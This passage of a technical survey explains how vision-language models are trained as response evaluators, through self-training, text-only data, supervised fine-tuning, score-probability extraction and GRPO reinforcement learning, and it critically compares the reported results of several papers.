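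It is hard to tell how much this matters in practice. The team trained LLaVA-1.5-7B, the base model for the smaller Prometheus-Vision, on the new data. Its correlation with human scores on Chen and colleagues' benchmark was 0.228, compared with 0.213 for Prometheus-Vision. The two datasets therefore did about equally well, but the benchmark wasn't designed to test user-written rubrics.

Most of the gain in correlation came from the single-answer examples. Training LLaVA-OneVision-7B on them alone raised the correlation from 0.151 to 0.311, and adding the pairs brought it to 0.314. The single-answer examples also improved pairwise accuracy, with ties included, slightly more than the pairs did (from 42.6% to 54.3%, against 54.1% for the pairs alone), although there were nearly twice as many single-answer examples as pairs.

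### Training on the model's own judgments

In *Self-Improving VLM Judges Without Human Annotations*, Lin, Hu and colleagues (2025) tried to train a judge without human preferences or a stronger teacher model. They started with Llama-3.2-11B-Vision-Instruct, an open VLM with 11 billion parameters, and about 100,000 images with questions from an existing dataset.

First, the model makes pairs in which one response should be better. For captions and other long answers, it responds to the question twice, then replaces one or two details in one response while keeping its length and style. In one example, the original describes a downtown with skyscrapers of 40 to 50 stories, and the altered version describes a quiet suburb with colonial buildings of 10 to 15 stories. For questions with short answers, the model responds 16 times. If at least five answers agree, the most common one becomes the preferred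 response, and a randomly chosen different answer becomes the other.

Next, the model judges each pair in both orders and explains its choice. Lin and colleagues keep the reasoning only if the model picks the expected response both times, which removes many verdicts that depended on the order. They then fine-tune the model on the remaining reasoning and verdicts. The improved model judges a new batch of pairs, and the cycle repeats, for four rounds in total.

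The expected verdicts are only assumptions. Five of the 16 answers can agree and all be wrong. The prompts for altering a response ask for "alternative" details, not false ones, so a change might correct a mistake, and the unaltered response may also contain mistakes.

The share of the data that passed the filter rose from 19% at the start to 43% by the fourth round. A judge that guessed at random for each order of the two responses would pass 25% of the time. The untrained model did worse than that, probably because it often favored a response for its position. Some of the early training examples must therefore be lucky guesses.

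Lin and colleagues tested the model on two sets of response pairs, VL-RewardBench and Multimodal RewardBench. The scores are pairwise accuracies.

| Benchmark and domain | Before | After four rounds |
|---|---|---|
| VL-RewardBench, general instructions | 0.297 | 0.503 |
| VL-RewardBench, hallucination | 0.304 | 0.514 |
| VL-RewardBench, reasoning | 0.549 | 0.596 |
| **VL-RewardBench, average** | **0.383** | **0.538** |
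| Multimodal RewardBench, general | 0.590 | 0.591 |
| Multimodal RewardBench, knowledge | 0.506 | 0.556 |
| Multimodal RewardBench, reasoning | 0.517 | 0.531 |
| Multimodal RewardBench, safety | 0.317 | 0.329 |
| Multimodal RewardBench, visual questions | 0.565 | 0.689 |
| **Multimodal RewardBench, average** | **0.499** | **0.539** |

Lin and colleagues report in their abstract that the VL-RewardBench score rose from 0.38 to 0.51. In their detailed results the final score is 0.538, the unweighted average of the three domains, and they don't explain why the abstract's figure is lower.

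On VL-RewardBench, the trained model scores about the same as Claude 3.5 Sonnet (0.536) and the 90-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2 (0.539), but below GPT-4o (0.624). Guessing between two responses would average 0.5. The untrained model mostly chose the wrong response on general instructions and hallucinations, and training brought it up to roughly the level of guessing. That is a real improvement, but an accuracy of 0.514 is too low to rely on for catching hallucinations as subtle as those in this benchmark.

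Most of the gains are on the kinds of mistakes the model was trained on. Training on altered details helped with hallucination, and training on majority answers helped with visual questions. Safety barely improved, and the training data had no harmful responses. The general score on Multimodal RewardBench was flat overall, but within it, accuracy at recognizing correct responses rose from 0.54 to 0.64 on questions from VisIT-Bench and fell from 0.58 to 0.52 on captions from NoCaps, whose images are more varied.

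Progress was also uneven from round to round. The hallucination score was 0.529 after the second round, 0.426 after the third and 0.514 after the fourth. Lin and colleagues used results on these same benchmarks to decide when to stop, so the final scores are probably slightly inflated.

### Right verdicts for the wrong reasons

The filter checks only the verdict, so it can let bad reasoning through. In an example from Lin and colleagues, two responses transcribe a long number in an image, and Response A has an extra zero. The model preferred Response B, as expected, but its reasoning never mentioned the digits. It liked B's remarks about the font, color and layout, and complained that A gave no context. This reasoning passes the filter and becomes an example of good judgment. An evaluator that learns from it will favor the more descriptive response, even when that is the one with the extra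 zero. (As printed, A's number has 14 digits and B's has 12, so if A has one zero too many, B has one too few and the expected verdict is doubtful too.)

This example comes from a variant of the method that used the original dataset's correct answers to determine the better response. Surprisingly, the model's own majority answers worked better, with average gains of 8.6% on VL-RewardBench's reasoning questions and 9.5% on visual questions, partly because more pairs passed the filter. Lin and colleagues suggest that majority voting may also select for sounder reasoning, but it's hard to see how, since the vote only determines which response should win and nothing checks the reasoning afterwards.

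Text evaluators often have this problem. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) found flawed critiques behind 26% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's correct verdicts, 34% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's and 44% of an open seven-billion-parameter evaluator's. Correct answers with flawed reasoning were rare in math problems, where a bad method seldom produces the right number, whereas a guess between two responses is right half the time. They counted a critique as flawed if it differed too much from a human one, so some of these critiques may have made valid points that the human critique didn't.

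*Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which two responses offered advertisements for a product called Tips, with a limit of 100 characters. People preferred the second response, mainly because the first exceeded the limit and left out the product's name. OpenAI's o3-mini also preferred the second, but it gave none of people's four reasons. It cited the response's emoji, its clear labels and a heading that claimed the advertisements were under 100 characters.

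Better filters are possible. *Judging the Justification* (Sun, Bai and colleagues, 2026) compares several judgments that reach the same correct verdict and trains the evaluator to prefer the best-justified ones. A simpler option for altered responses would be to compare the text before and after the alteration to find which detail changed, then keep only reasoning that mentions that detail.

Even without such a check, the reasoning seems to improve with training. When one description mentioned a blue bus and another a red one, the model treated both as accurate in the first round and chose the red bus because that description was more engaging. By the third round, it rejected one description partly because the color was wrong. In a blind comparison of 20 examples, the later reasoning was better in 55% of cases and the earlier in 10%.

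### What text-only examples contribute

In *FLEX-Judge*, Ko, Kim and colleagues (2025) trained an image evaluator on about 1,000 text-only examples. They had JudgeLRM-7B, a text evaluator, grade pairs of chatbot responses from a collection of 100,000, and kept the roughly 20,000 judgments whose scores matched GPT-4o's. From these they chose 1,000 with long reasoning, assuming that harder cases need more of it. They turned half into single-answer examples and randomly converted some of the 1–10 scores to a 1–5 scale. Fine-tuning Qwen2.5-VL-7B, an open VLM, on this data took about an hour and a half on two GPUs.

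| Measure | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | After text-only training | LLaVA-Critic-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation with human scores | 0.165 | 0.332 | 0.314 |
| Pairwise accuracy, ties included | 42.3% | 53.8% | 55.6% |
| VL-RewardBench, overall | 36.3% | 48.6% | 43.7% |
| VL-RewardBench, hallucination | 33.1% | 43.4% | 38.5% |
| VL-RewardBench, reasoning | 48.2% | 62.9% | 53.8% |

The comparison with LLaVA-Critic doesn't isolate the effect of the data, because the two evaluators started from different VLMs. The improvement over Qwen2.5-VL-7B is better evidence of that effect. A thousand text examples can't have taught the model visual skills, so they must have helped it use abilities it already had. They probably taught it to work through a response before judging it, and to use the scoring scale properly. The results by domain fit this explanation, since accuracy rose more on reasoning than on hallucination,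 where it is still below 50%.

As Ko and colleagues added text-only training examples, the evaluator improved on text benchmarks but got worse on benchmarks with images. They attribute the decline to forgetting, in which training on text alone erodes the model's ability to use images.

They also trained a version on 1,000 image examples made from RLHF-V. It did worse, and they conclude that data quality matters more than whether the data includes images. That may be true, but this experiment is poor evidence for it. The image examples had no GPT-4o scores to filter out bad judgments, and the resulting evaluator's pairwise accuracy was 19.8%, less than half that of the untrained model. Such a large drop suggests a fault unrelated to images, in the examples or their format.

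### Comparing the sources

| Source of examples | Likely label errors | Reported cost | Teacher | Mistakes in the responses | Criteria |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responses written to a requested score (Perception Collection) | The response misses the requested score | None given; at least 200,000 GPT-4V calls | GPT-4V for nearly everything | Staged by the teacher | 15,000 rubrics |
| Real responses graded by a teacher | The teacher misreads the image or lets one quality color another | $0.004 per instruction in VLFeedback | GPT-4V or GPT-4o | Real | Three aspects in VLFeedback, seven prompts in LLaVA-Critic |
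| Human preferences (LLaVA-RLHF) | People disagree on close calls | $0.30 per pair | None for the preferences | Real, from one model | Hallucination, then helpfulness |
| Human corrections (RLHF-V) | The annotator overlooks a mistake | None given | None for the corrections | Real | Accuracy about the image |
| Self-training | The majority is wrong, or the altered response is no worse | 400 GPU-hours | None | Altered details and the model's own wrong answers | One general prompt |
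| Text-only judgments (FLEX-Judge) | JudgeLRM and GPT-4o make the same error | 3 GPU-hours for training alone | JudgeLRM and GPT-4o | None involving images | General qualities such as relevance and accuracy |

Human labels may cost less than people assume. Lin and colleagues estimate that having humans annotate an equivalent of their dataset would cost $500,000 to $1 million, compared with $5,000 to $10,000 for GPT-4. Sun and colleagues paid 30 cents per preference, and at that rate 100,000 preferences would cost $30,000. Lin and colleagues' estimate may be higher because it includes written reasons, which take much longer than choosing between two responses. Some large datasets are already human-labeled, such as MM-RLHF, which has 120,000 examples according to the survey *Aligning Multimodal LLM with Human Preference* (2025).

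None of these sources combines real mistakes with the many criteria that rubric-based grading needs. The one source with many criteria has staged mistakes. A teacher model could easily fill this gap by grading each real response under several rubrics. Using three rubrics for each of 150,000 responses would require 450,000 grades. Even at $0.004 per grade, the cost of an entire VLFeedback prompt, the total would be $1,800, although long rubrics and detailed feedback would add to it.

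## Teaching the model to write feedback and then a score

Developers turn graded examples into an evaluator by supervised fine-tuning, which trains an existing model to reproduce given outputs, in this case the feedback followed by the score. This doesn't require a new kind of network. Lee and colleagues trained LLaVA-1.5, a general-purpose VLM, to write evaluations.

### The path of one example

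LLaVA-1.5 has three parts. A vision encoder called CLIP turns the image into vectors, which are lists of numbers. A language model called Vicuna reads and writes text. A small network connects the two by converting CLIP's vectors into the kind that Vicuna uses for words.

For example, the software resizes the photograph of the telephone and papers to 336 by 336 pixels and cuts it into 24 rows of 24 patches. CLIP produces a vector of 1,024 numbers for each of the 576 patches, and the connecting network converts each into a longer vector, with 4,096 numbers in the seven-billion-parameter model or 5,120 in the larger one. Vicuna receives these 576 vectors first, then the prompt, which contains the instruction, the response, the reference answer and the rubric. It then writes the feedback and score one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time.

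The fixed grid limits how much image detail reaches the evaluator. A scanned page with 60 lines of text gets fewer than six pixels per line, and later parts of the model can't recover detail that the encoder never received. This probably explains some of Prometheus-Vision's weakness on text-rich images.

Vicuna processes its input from left to right and the image comes before the rubric, so the 576 image vectors are the same for every rubric. Vicuna then has to pick out the ones relevant to the criterion.

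### What the loss rewards

Let x stand for everything the evaluator receives (image, instruction, response, rubric and reference answer), and let y₁ to y_T be the tokens of the feedback and score in the training example. The loss is

L = −Σₜ log p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

Here p is the probability that the model gives to the correct next token when it has the input and all the correct tokens before it. Training adjusts the model's weights to make L smaller. The sum can be split into two parts:

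L = −log p(feedback | x) − log p(score | x, feedback)

The score is a single token among perhaps a hundred. Suppose the model's average loss on the other 99 is 0.8, an invented but plausible figure. If the model gave each of the five possible scores the same probability, its loss on the score token would be ln 5, or 1.61. That is 2% of a total loss of about 81. The model can therefore achieve most of the possible reduction in loss by learning to write feedback like GPT-4V's, even if it hardly learns to score.

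The feedback also contains the verdict, so a model that learns when to write "fails to mention the adapter" has learned something about grading. But the loss gives "fails" no more weight than "the". It also ignores how far apart two scores are. If the correct score is 5 and the model gives it a probability of 0.2, the loss is the same whether the rest of the probability is on 4 or on 1.

Another weakness is that, during training, the score always follows GPT-4V's feedback. If that feedback is full of praise, the model can predict a 5 without using the image. In use, the score follows the model's own feedback, which may be wrong. A low loss on the score token is therefore poor evidence that the model grades well. Developers could give the score token more weight, or use reinforcement learning to reward the final score directly.

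### Why the feedback comes first

A language model can use what it has already written, so writing the feedback first lets it name the four objects in the photograph, compare them with the response, and use that analysis to choose a score. Feedback written after the score comes too late to inform it and becomes a justification for it. Lee and colleagues compare their training to chain-of-thought fine-tuning, in which a model learns to write out its reasoning before its answer.

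Some evidence from text-only models suggests that learning to write feedback improves the scores. When Kim and colleagues trained the text-only Prometheus without feedback, its scores correlated less well with the labels. The experiment doesn't show why, but the feedback may help the model reason while grading, or it may simply give the model more to learn from than a one-digit score.

Lee and colleagues put a fixed phrase, "So the overall score is", between the feedback and the score, and found that it prevents "degeneration" when the evaluator is in use. They don't define "degeneration" or say how often it occurred. The term usually means that a model repeats itself or rambles, which here could leave the user without a score. The phrase plausibly helps because a model is much more likely to write a digit after "So the overall score is" than directly after a paragraph of prose.

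The evaluation prompt specifies a different format, with the word RESULT in square brackets before the number. KAIST AI, the research group that released Prometheus-Vision, gives the same instruction on the model's page. But in the published example of the evaluator's output, the score follows the fixed phrase. A program that extracts the scores should accept both formats.

### Two training recipes

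Lee and colleagues froze the vision encoder and the language model and trained only the connecting network, according to the appendix to their preprint. They trained it for one epoch, or one pass through the data, at a learning rate of 0.001. The connecting network has about 21 million parameters in the smaller model and 31 million in the larger, less than 0.4% of each model's parameters. With 32 examples on each of eight GPUs, one pass through the 150,000 examples would take fewer than 600 updates.

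If that description is right, the weights that process the rubric and generate the feedback never changed. Training could affect the feedback only through the 576 image vectors, which would have to act as a sort of learned prompt as well as a description of the image. Learned prompts can greatly change the format and tone of a model's output. But the connecting network produces these vectors without access to the rubric, so they can't contain information about how to apply that particular rubric. That ability would have to come from the frozen language model.

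The reported settings make sense for training a connecting network. LLaVA-1.5 was trained in two stages. The first trained only the connecting network, with the same learning rate of 0.001, the same schedule and 256 examples per update, which is what eight GPUs with 32 examples each would give. The second also trained the language model, at a learning rate fifty times lower. If Lee and colleagues had trained the language model too, a rate of 0.001 would probably have damaged it.

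It's less clear which language model they started from. The main text names LLaVA-1.5, while the appendix names the 13-billion-parameter Vicuna and mentions no smaller model for the smaller evaluator. LLaVA-1.5's language model is a version of Vicuna that had already been trained to work with images. The page from KAIST AI has code for running the evaluator but no training settings, so it doesn't show which model was used. Comparing the released weights with those of LLaVA-1.5 and plain Vicuna would show this, because if the language model was frozen, its weights should be identical to one of the two.

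*LLaVA-Critic* fine-tuned a newer VLM, LLaVA-OneVision, at a learning rate 500 times lower than the one for Prometheus-Vision. Some prompts in its training data ask for the score first and others for the reasons first, so the model learns to follow whichever order the prompt requests.

| | Prometheus-Vision | LLaVA-Critic |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | LLaVA-1.5, 7B and 13B | LLaVA-OneVision, 7B and 72B |
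| Training examples | 150,000 | 113,000 |
| Passes through the data | 1 | 1 |
| Learning rate | 0.001 | 0.000002 |
| Order of output | Feedback, then score | Set by the prompt |
| Formats | Single-answer scoring | Single-answer scoring and pairwise comparison |

These differences make it hard to attribute either evaluator's results to its data alone. Even when both teams started from LLaVA-1.5-7B, their training methods may have differed as well as their data.

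### Larger models and more data

Lee and colleagues measured the Pearson correlation between their evaluators' scores and GPT-4V's on eight benchmarks, before and after training. Because GPT-4V was the teacher, these correlations show how well the models learned to grade as it does.

| Benchmark | 7B before | 7B after | 13B before | 13B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-Bench | 0.278 | 0.411 | −0.005 | 0.786 |
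| VisIT-Bench | 0.408 | 0.662 | 0.597 | 0.574 |
| Perception-Bench | 0.602 | 0.700 | 0.505 | 0.832 |
| OKVQA | 0.605 | 0.608 | 0.548 | 0.653 |
| VQAv2 | 0.200 | 0.455 | 0.346 | 0.393 |
| TextVQA | 0.290 | 0.487 | 0.409 | 0.512 |
| COCO-Captions | 0.248 | 0.434 | 0.157 | 0.508 |
| NoCaps | 0.155 | 0.327 | 0.111 | 0.417 |

Before training, the larger model was no better at this than the smaller one. The averages were 0.33 and 0.35. After training they were 0.58 and 0.51, and the larger model was ahead on six of the eight benchmarks. The extra parameters seem to have paid off only once the model had learned what grading involves. (The biggest jump, on LLaVA-Bench, rests on only 60 questions.)

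Training helped in 15 of the 16 comparisons. The exception is the 13-billion-parameter model on VisIT-Bench, where the correlation fell slightly. This contradicts Lee and colleagues' claim that training improved both sizes on all three long-answer benchmarks in the top rows. On LLaVA-Bench, the smaller model's rank correlations also fell slightly, although its Pearson correlation rose.

*LLaVA-Critic* compared a wider range of sizes, using GPT-4o's scores as the standard. The correlation was 0.732 for the 7-billion-parameter evaluator and 0.754 for the 72-billion-parameter one. LLaVA-OneVision-72B without the extra training reached 0.634, so a small model with that training imitated GPT-4o better than a model ten times its size without it. GPT-4o had also written the scores in the training data, under prompts from the same benchmarks. The result is good evidence that a small model can easily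 learn another model's scoring habits, but weaker evidence about whether it can notice mistakes in an image, where a larger model might have a bigger advantage.

The team also found that the smaller evaluator did better when trained on the full 113,000 examples than on 53,000. That supports collecting more data, but larger sets are usually more varied too, and this comparison doesn't separate the effect of size from that of variety. For rubric-based grading, 60,000 more examples under the same few prompts would probably help less than 60,000 under new rubrics.

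### What happens when the format changes

In the *LLaVA-Critic* comparison, Prometheus-Vision could not follow a prompt that asked it to choose between two responses, because it had been trained only to score one response at a time. An evaluator trained this way can become less flexible than the model it started from, since the task description never changes during training and the model isn't rewarded for reading it.

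Training on one format doesn't always have this effect. LLaVA-OneVision got better at pairwise comparison even when the LLaVA-Critic team trained it only on single-answer examples. It started out stronger than LLaVA-1.5, the learning rate was much lower, and the single-answer examples came with seven different prompts. Any of these could explain why it stayed flexible.

In *Prometheus 2*, Kim, Suk and colleagues (2024) dealt with the problem for text by training one copy of a model to score single answers and another to compare pairs of answers, then merging their weights. On four benchmarks for each format, the merged evaluator agreed more closely with people and proprietary evaluators than any other open evaluator they tested.

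Someone who only has Prometheus-Vision can still compare two responses by scoring each one separately, but two good responses will often both get a 4. Whether that counts as a tie depends on how the user interprets the score.

### Reading off the score

Suppose that, when the evaluator reaches the end of the fixed phrase, it gives these probabilities to the five possible scores.

| Score | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
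|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.20 |

The simplest method is to sample one output and take its score. Here, that gives a 4 in fewer than half of runs and a 1 or a 2 in one run out of ten. Averaging several samples gives a steadier score. The standard deviation of one sample is 0.94, so an average of three typically differs from the model's expected score by about 0.54, and an average of ten by about 0.30.

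This noise is large. Lee and colleagues sampled GPT-4V's scores six times, split them into two sets of three, and compared the sets. The correlation was 0.870 on Perception-Bench but only 0.579 on COCO-Captions. Even a perfect copy of GPT-4V would correlate only moderately with GPT-4V's scores on COCO-Captions.

Since an open model's probabilities are available, the user can skip the sampling and calculate the expected score, which is each score multiplied by its probability:

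1 × 0.02 + 2 × 0.08 + 3 × 0.25 + 4 × 0.45 + 5 × 0.20 = 3.73

If the model gives some probability to tokens other than the five digits, the user first rescales the digits' probabilities to add up to 1. *RubriX* (Paramasivam and Rajkumar, 2026) describes how G-Eval, an earlier method for grading text with GPT models, uses the expected score to get finer scores. Expected scores can also break ties. A second response with probabilities of 0, 0.02, 0.10, 0.58 and 0.30 would also most likely get a 4, but its expected score is 4.16.

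Sampling settings can shift the average as well as add noise. Lee and colleagues used top-p sampling at 0.9, which keeps only the most likely tokens that together reach 90% of the probability. In the example, that leaves 3, 4 and 5, so the evaluator could no longer give a low score and the average of many samples would approach 3.94 instead of 3.73. The script from KAIST AI defaults to no top-p and a temperature of 0.2, whereas the paper used a temperature of 1.0. A low temperature exaggerates the differences between probabilities, and at 0.2 this evaluator would return a 4 about 93% of the time. Users who run the script with its defaults will get steadier scores than those in the paper, but they won't be repeating its method.

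The expected score has a less obvious limitation when the feedback comes first. The probabilities depend on the feedback that the model has just written, and by then it has usually made up its mind. If the feedback ends with strong praise, nearly all the probability may be on 5, whereas another run might have produced a complaint and a 3. For a score s and feedback f, the variance splits into two parts:

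Var(s) = E[Var(s | f)] + Var(E[s | f])

Calculating the expected score removes the first part, the uncertainty left after the feedback. The second part comes from the choice of feedback, and only more samples can reduce it. The best estimate therefore comes from sampling several pieces of feedback and averaging the expected scores that follow them. A prompt that asks for the score first avoids the problem and needs only one token, but the model then can't use its analysis to choose the score.

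An expected score also treats the levels as evenly spaced, which a user's rubric may not justify. It can also hide a split between two very different scores. If the evaluator can't determine whether the object in the photograph is a mobile phone or a landline, it might put half the probability on 1 and half on 5, giving an expected score of 3, which is wrong in either case. Someone who wants to keep only responses that deserve at least a 4 would do better to add the probabilities of 4 and 5, which total 0.65 in the first example.

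### Scoring the levels without writing anything

RubriX, which Paramasivam and Rajkumar released in October 2026, assigns a probability to each level of a rubric without generating text. It grades text only. An encoder based on Qwen3-8B, an open language model, turns the conversation, response and criterion into one vector, and the description of each level into its own vector. Two small networks map these vectors into a shared space of 512 dimensions, where the description that fits the response should be closest to it.

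For a rubric with K levels, the score of level k is 100 times the cosine similarity between the two vectors, and the probabilities are

pₖ = exp(sₖ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ)

The factor of 100 magnifies small differences in similarity. For one level to have a probability of 0.45 and another 0.25, as in the earlier example, their similarities need to differ by only about 0.006.

Paramasivam and Rajkumar also changed the loss so that near misses cost less than bad ones. They added a term called the ranked probability score to the usual loss on the correct level:

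RPS = 1/(K − 1) × Σₖ (Pₖ − 1[y ≤ k])², summed over k from 1 to K − 1

Pₖ is the predicted probability that the level is k or lower, y is the correct level, and the bracket equals 1 if y is at most k and 0 otherwise. Suppose the correct level is 4 and the model gives it a probability of 0.45. If the other 0.55 is all on level 3, the RPS is 0.076. If it is all on level 1, the RPS is 0.227, three times as high, while the ordinary loss is 0.80 in both cases. During training, they kept adjusting the weight of the new term so that it contributed about as much as the ordinary loss. The new term doesn't require leaving out the feedback, so it could also be added to the loss on the score token of an evaluator like Prometheus-Vision.

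They trained RubriX on 34,261 examples covering 2,284 criteria. Training took 2.8 hours on one GPU. About two-thirds of the examples came from the dataset behind the text-only Prometheus, with no more than 25 per criterion. Another 8,039 came from a proprietary set of machine-written examples, which they kept only if an independent grader chose the intended level without being told it.

On rubrics absent from its training data, RubriX chose the labeled level 75.4% of the time. Jev, a commercial model that also returns a probability for each option, scored 57.1%, and Qwen3-8B without extra training scored 49.8%. But 74% of these test items came from the Prometheus dataset, where GPT-4 wrote each response to match a requested score. The test therefore mostly measures how well RubriX recovers those requested scores.

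RubriX's results were weaker on the eight sets that people had labeled, where Jev was the most accurate of the three on six and Qwen3-8B on two. The most informative comparison for user-written rubrics is on BiGGen, a benchmark in which each question has its own rubric and people score the responses. Paramasivam and Rajkumar measured how well each model ranked the responses to a question. RubriX had a correlation of 0.434 with people, compared with 0.527 for plain Qwen3-8B, the model it was built from. They recommend RubriX for people who have labeled examples from their own field to train it on.

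Its clearest advantage is speed on long rubrics. Because it reads the levels separately from the response, it can store their vectors and reuse them. A judgment takes about 28 milliseconds, whether each of five levels has 10 tokens or 3,000. Qwen3-8B takes 32 milliseconds with the short levels and 516 with the long ones. The saving is small for a rubric like the one about the telephone, which has a sentence or two per level. But Qwen3-8B produced only one token in these tests, and an evaluator that writes a hundred tokens of feedback would be much slower. The tests don't include a feedback-writing evaluator of a similar size, so they don't show how much accuracy the feedback would add.

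Paramasivam and Rajkumar acknowledge that the model never processes the response and a level description together, which limits it when a verdict depends on a specific fact. For example, one criterion requires a woman's height to be given as between 165 and 175 cm. One vector would have to preserve that range and the other the height in the response, and the similarity score would have to show whether the height falls within the range. An evaluator that processes both texts together can compare the numbers directly.

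Users also lose the explanation if a model gives only a score. When Prometheus-Vision criticized a response for not calling the telephone a mobile phone, readers could check that complaint against the photograph, which they couldn't have done with only a score of 4. Developers can also use feedback to see what to fix in the model being graded, even though the feedback doesn't always match the score that follows it. To grade a large batch of responses, a user could score them all with a fast model and ask for written feedback only where the score probabilities are spread over several levels.

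## Reinforcement learning on the final verdict

Supervised fine-tuning trains an evaluator to write like its teacher, whether or not that leads to the right grade. In reinforcement learning, the evaluator writes its own judgments, a program compares each final verdict with a label, and training makes judgments with correct verdicts more likely. The training data doesn't need example explanations, so a preference between two responses is enough.

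### How GRPO works

Most evaluators trained this way use group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which comes from DeepSeekMath, a 2024 project on mathematical reasoning. For each training example, the evaluator samples a group of G judgments, and each one earns a reward r. The advantage of judgment i measures how much better it did than the rest of its group:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r₁, …, r_G)) / std(r₁, …, r_G)

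Older methods train a second network to predict the reward. GRPO uses the group's average instead, as *Tricks or Traps?* (2025) explains.

Suppose two responses describe the photograph of the telephone and papers. Response A names everything correctly, while Response B is longer but calls the telephone a television remote. The label marks A as better, and the evaluator samples four judgments, which are invented for this example.

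| Judgment | Main reason given | Verdict | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | B mistakes the telephone for a remote | A | 1 | +1 |
| 2 | B explains each object at more length | B | 0 | −1 |
| 3 | B is better organized | B | 0 | −1 |
| 4 | A has a friendlier tone | A | 1 | +1 |

The mean and standard deviation of the rewards are both 0.5, so the advantages are +1 and −1. Training then raises the probability of every token in judgments 1 and 4 and lowers it for every token in judgments 2 and 3. The verdict is a tiny part of the loss in supervised fine-tuning, but here it determines the direction of the update for the whole explanation.

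Judgment 4 shows the weakness of rewarding only the verdict. Its reason is irrelevant, but it receives the same reward as judgment 1, just as flawed reasoning can pass a filter that checks only the verdict. Over many examples, training should reinforce reasons that predict the label. But if friendlier responses tend to be better in the training data, the evaluator may learn to favor friendliness.

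GRPO also limits how far each update can go. If ρ is a token's new probability divided by its old one, training maximizes

min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A)

minus a penalty for drifting away from the starting model. With ε at 0.2, a common setting, a token in a good judgment earns nothing more once its probability has risen by 20%.

When every judgment in a group earns the same reward, all the advantages are zero and the group provides no learning signal. If the evaluator is right 90% of the time, this happens in about two-thirds of groups of four samples and about 3% of groups of 32. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that GRPO often uses far more samples per prompt than older methods because the advantage depends entirely on comparison within the group.

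### Rewarding the right preference

In *LLaVA-Critic-R1*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on the roughly 40,000 response pairs in the LLaVA-Critic dataset. They removed GPT's explanations and the evaluation criteria so that the model would work out its own way of comparing responses. The reward is 0.9 for matching the labeled preference, including ties, plus 0.1 for putting the reasoning first and the answer in a marked place.

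They also tried supervised fine-tuning on the same data, so this is one of the cleaner comparisons of the two methods. The scores below are from two sets of response pairs, VL-RewardBench and the MM-RLHF benchmark.

| Training | VL-RewardBench | MM-RLHF | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.7 | 71.8 | 61.3 |
| Supervised, 40,000 pairs with GPT's reasons | 51.9 | 72.1 | 62.0 |
| Supervised, all 113,000 examples (best version) | 52.5 | 72.5 | 62.5 |
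| Reinforcement learning, format reward only | 55.6 | 69.6 | 62.6 |
| Supervised, then reinforcement learning (best version) | 57.9 | 77.0 | 67.5 |
| Reinforcement learning alone | 61.5 | 74.7 | 68.1 |

Supervised fine-tuning barely raised the average, while reinforcement learning on the same pairs raised it by almost seven points. The format-only model shows that most of this gain didn't come from learning to reason before answering. On seven benchmarks of perception and general visual questions, full training raised the average from 58.6 to 60.7, while format-only training lowered it to 57.4. Learning to choose the better response therefore seems to have also improved how the model uses images.

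The trained model still misses many good answers when it judges its own responses. When it answered each MathVision question 128 times, at least one answer was right for 97.7% of questions, though some of those were surely lucky guesses. When it picked a winner by comparing its answers in pairs, it was right on 44.1% of questions, compared with 32.9% for taking the most common answer.

Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *R1-Reward*, ran into the problem of reasoning that doesn't matter. During training, their evaluator sometimes argued that Response 2 was better and then answered "1". If the answer happened to be right, the reward reinforced the contradiction. They added a second model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct, to check whether the reasoning and the answer agree, and defined the reward as

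reward = result × (1 + 0.5 × consistency) + 0.5 × format

Each term on the right is 0 or 1. With the correct format, a right answer that follows from the reasoning earns 2, a right answer that contradicts it earns 1.5, and any wrong answer earns 0.5. The multiplication matters because a separate consistency bonus would also reward consistent arguments for the wrong response. The consistency check doesn't test whether the reasoning is good, though. Judgment 4 in the table above would pass, since praising A's tone is consistent with choosing A.

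R1-Reward replaces GRPO with a modified algorithm called StableReinforce, which addresses two sources of instability that Zhang and colleagues found. The first is the clipping formula, which doesn't limit the loss when the advantage is negative and a token's probability has risen sharply. In their example, one such token produces a loss of 19,930. StableReinforce therefore limits the probability ratio ρ itself to between 0.001 and 1,000. The second is normalization over a large batch. If 255 judgments are right and one is wrong, the wrong one gets an advantage of about −16. StableReinforce ignores any advantage beyond ±3. This keeps training stable but discards the only mistake in the batch, which could be the most useful example or a mislabeled one. GRPO's small groups mostly avoid this problem, since a single wrong judgment among four has an advantage of only −1.73.

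After supervised fine-tuning on GPT-4o's reasoning, the model scored 64.8% on VL-RewardBench, and reinforcement learning raised that to 71.9%. Accuracy on hallucinations rose most, from 72.3% to 85.7%. But reinforcement learning also added five passes through the hardest examples, those that GPT-4o had failed at least once. Zhang and colleagues didn't test whether more supervised training on those examples would also have helped.

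They report that reinforcement learning without the supervised stage gave poor and unstable results, yet it worked well for Wang and colleagues, who started from the same model. The two teams used different algorithms, which may explain the different results. *MR. Judge* (2025) suggests that heavy supervised fine-tuning can hinder reinforcement learning by making a model's outputs less varied. In GRPO, when a model's judgments in a group are so similar that they all get the same reward, their advantages are zero.

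### Observations first, then scores

An evaluator can earn the reward for a correct verdict without looking closely at the image if the better response is usually also the better-written one. Kumar, Feng and Tang (2026) tried to prevent this in *MJ1* by having their evaluator compare two responses in five stages, always in the same order.

1. It describes what each image shows.
2. It lists the claims that each response makes.
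3. It checks every claim against its own description.
4. It compares the responses on criteria for that type of task.
5. It gives each response a different whole-number score from 1 to 10.

For the photograph of the telephone, the evaluator would have to write "a cordless telephone" before checking the claim that the object is a remote. Kumar and colleagues put the description first because VLMs attend less to the image as their output gets longer. The design depends on that description being right, because an evaluator that mistakes the telephone for a remote will mark the wrong claim as verified.

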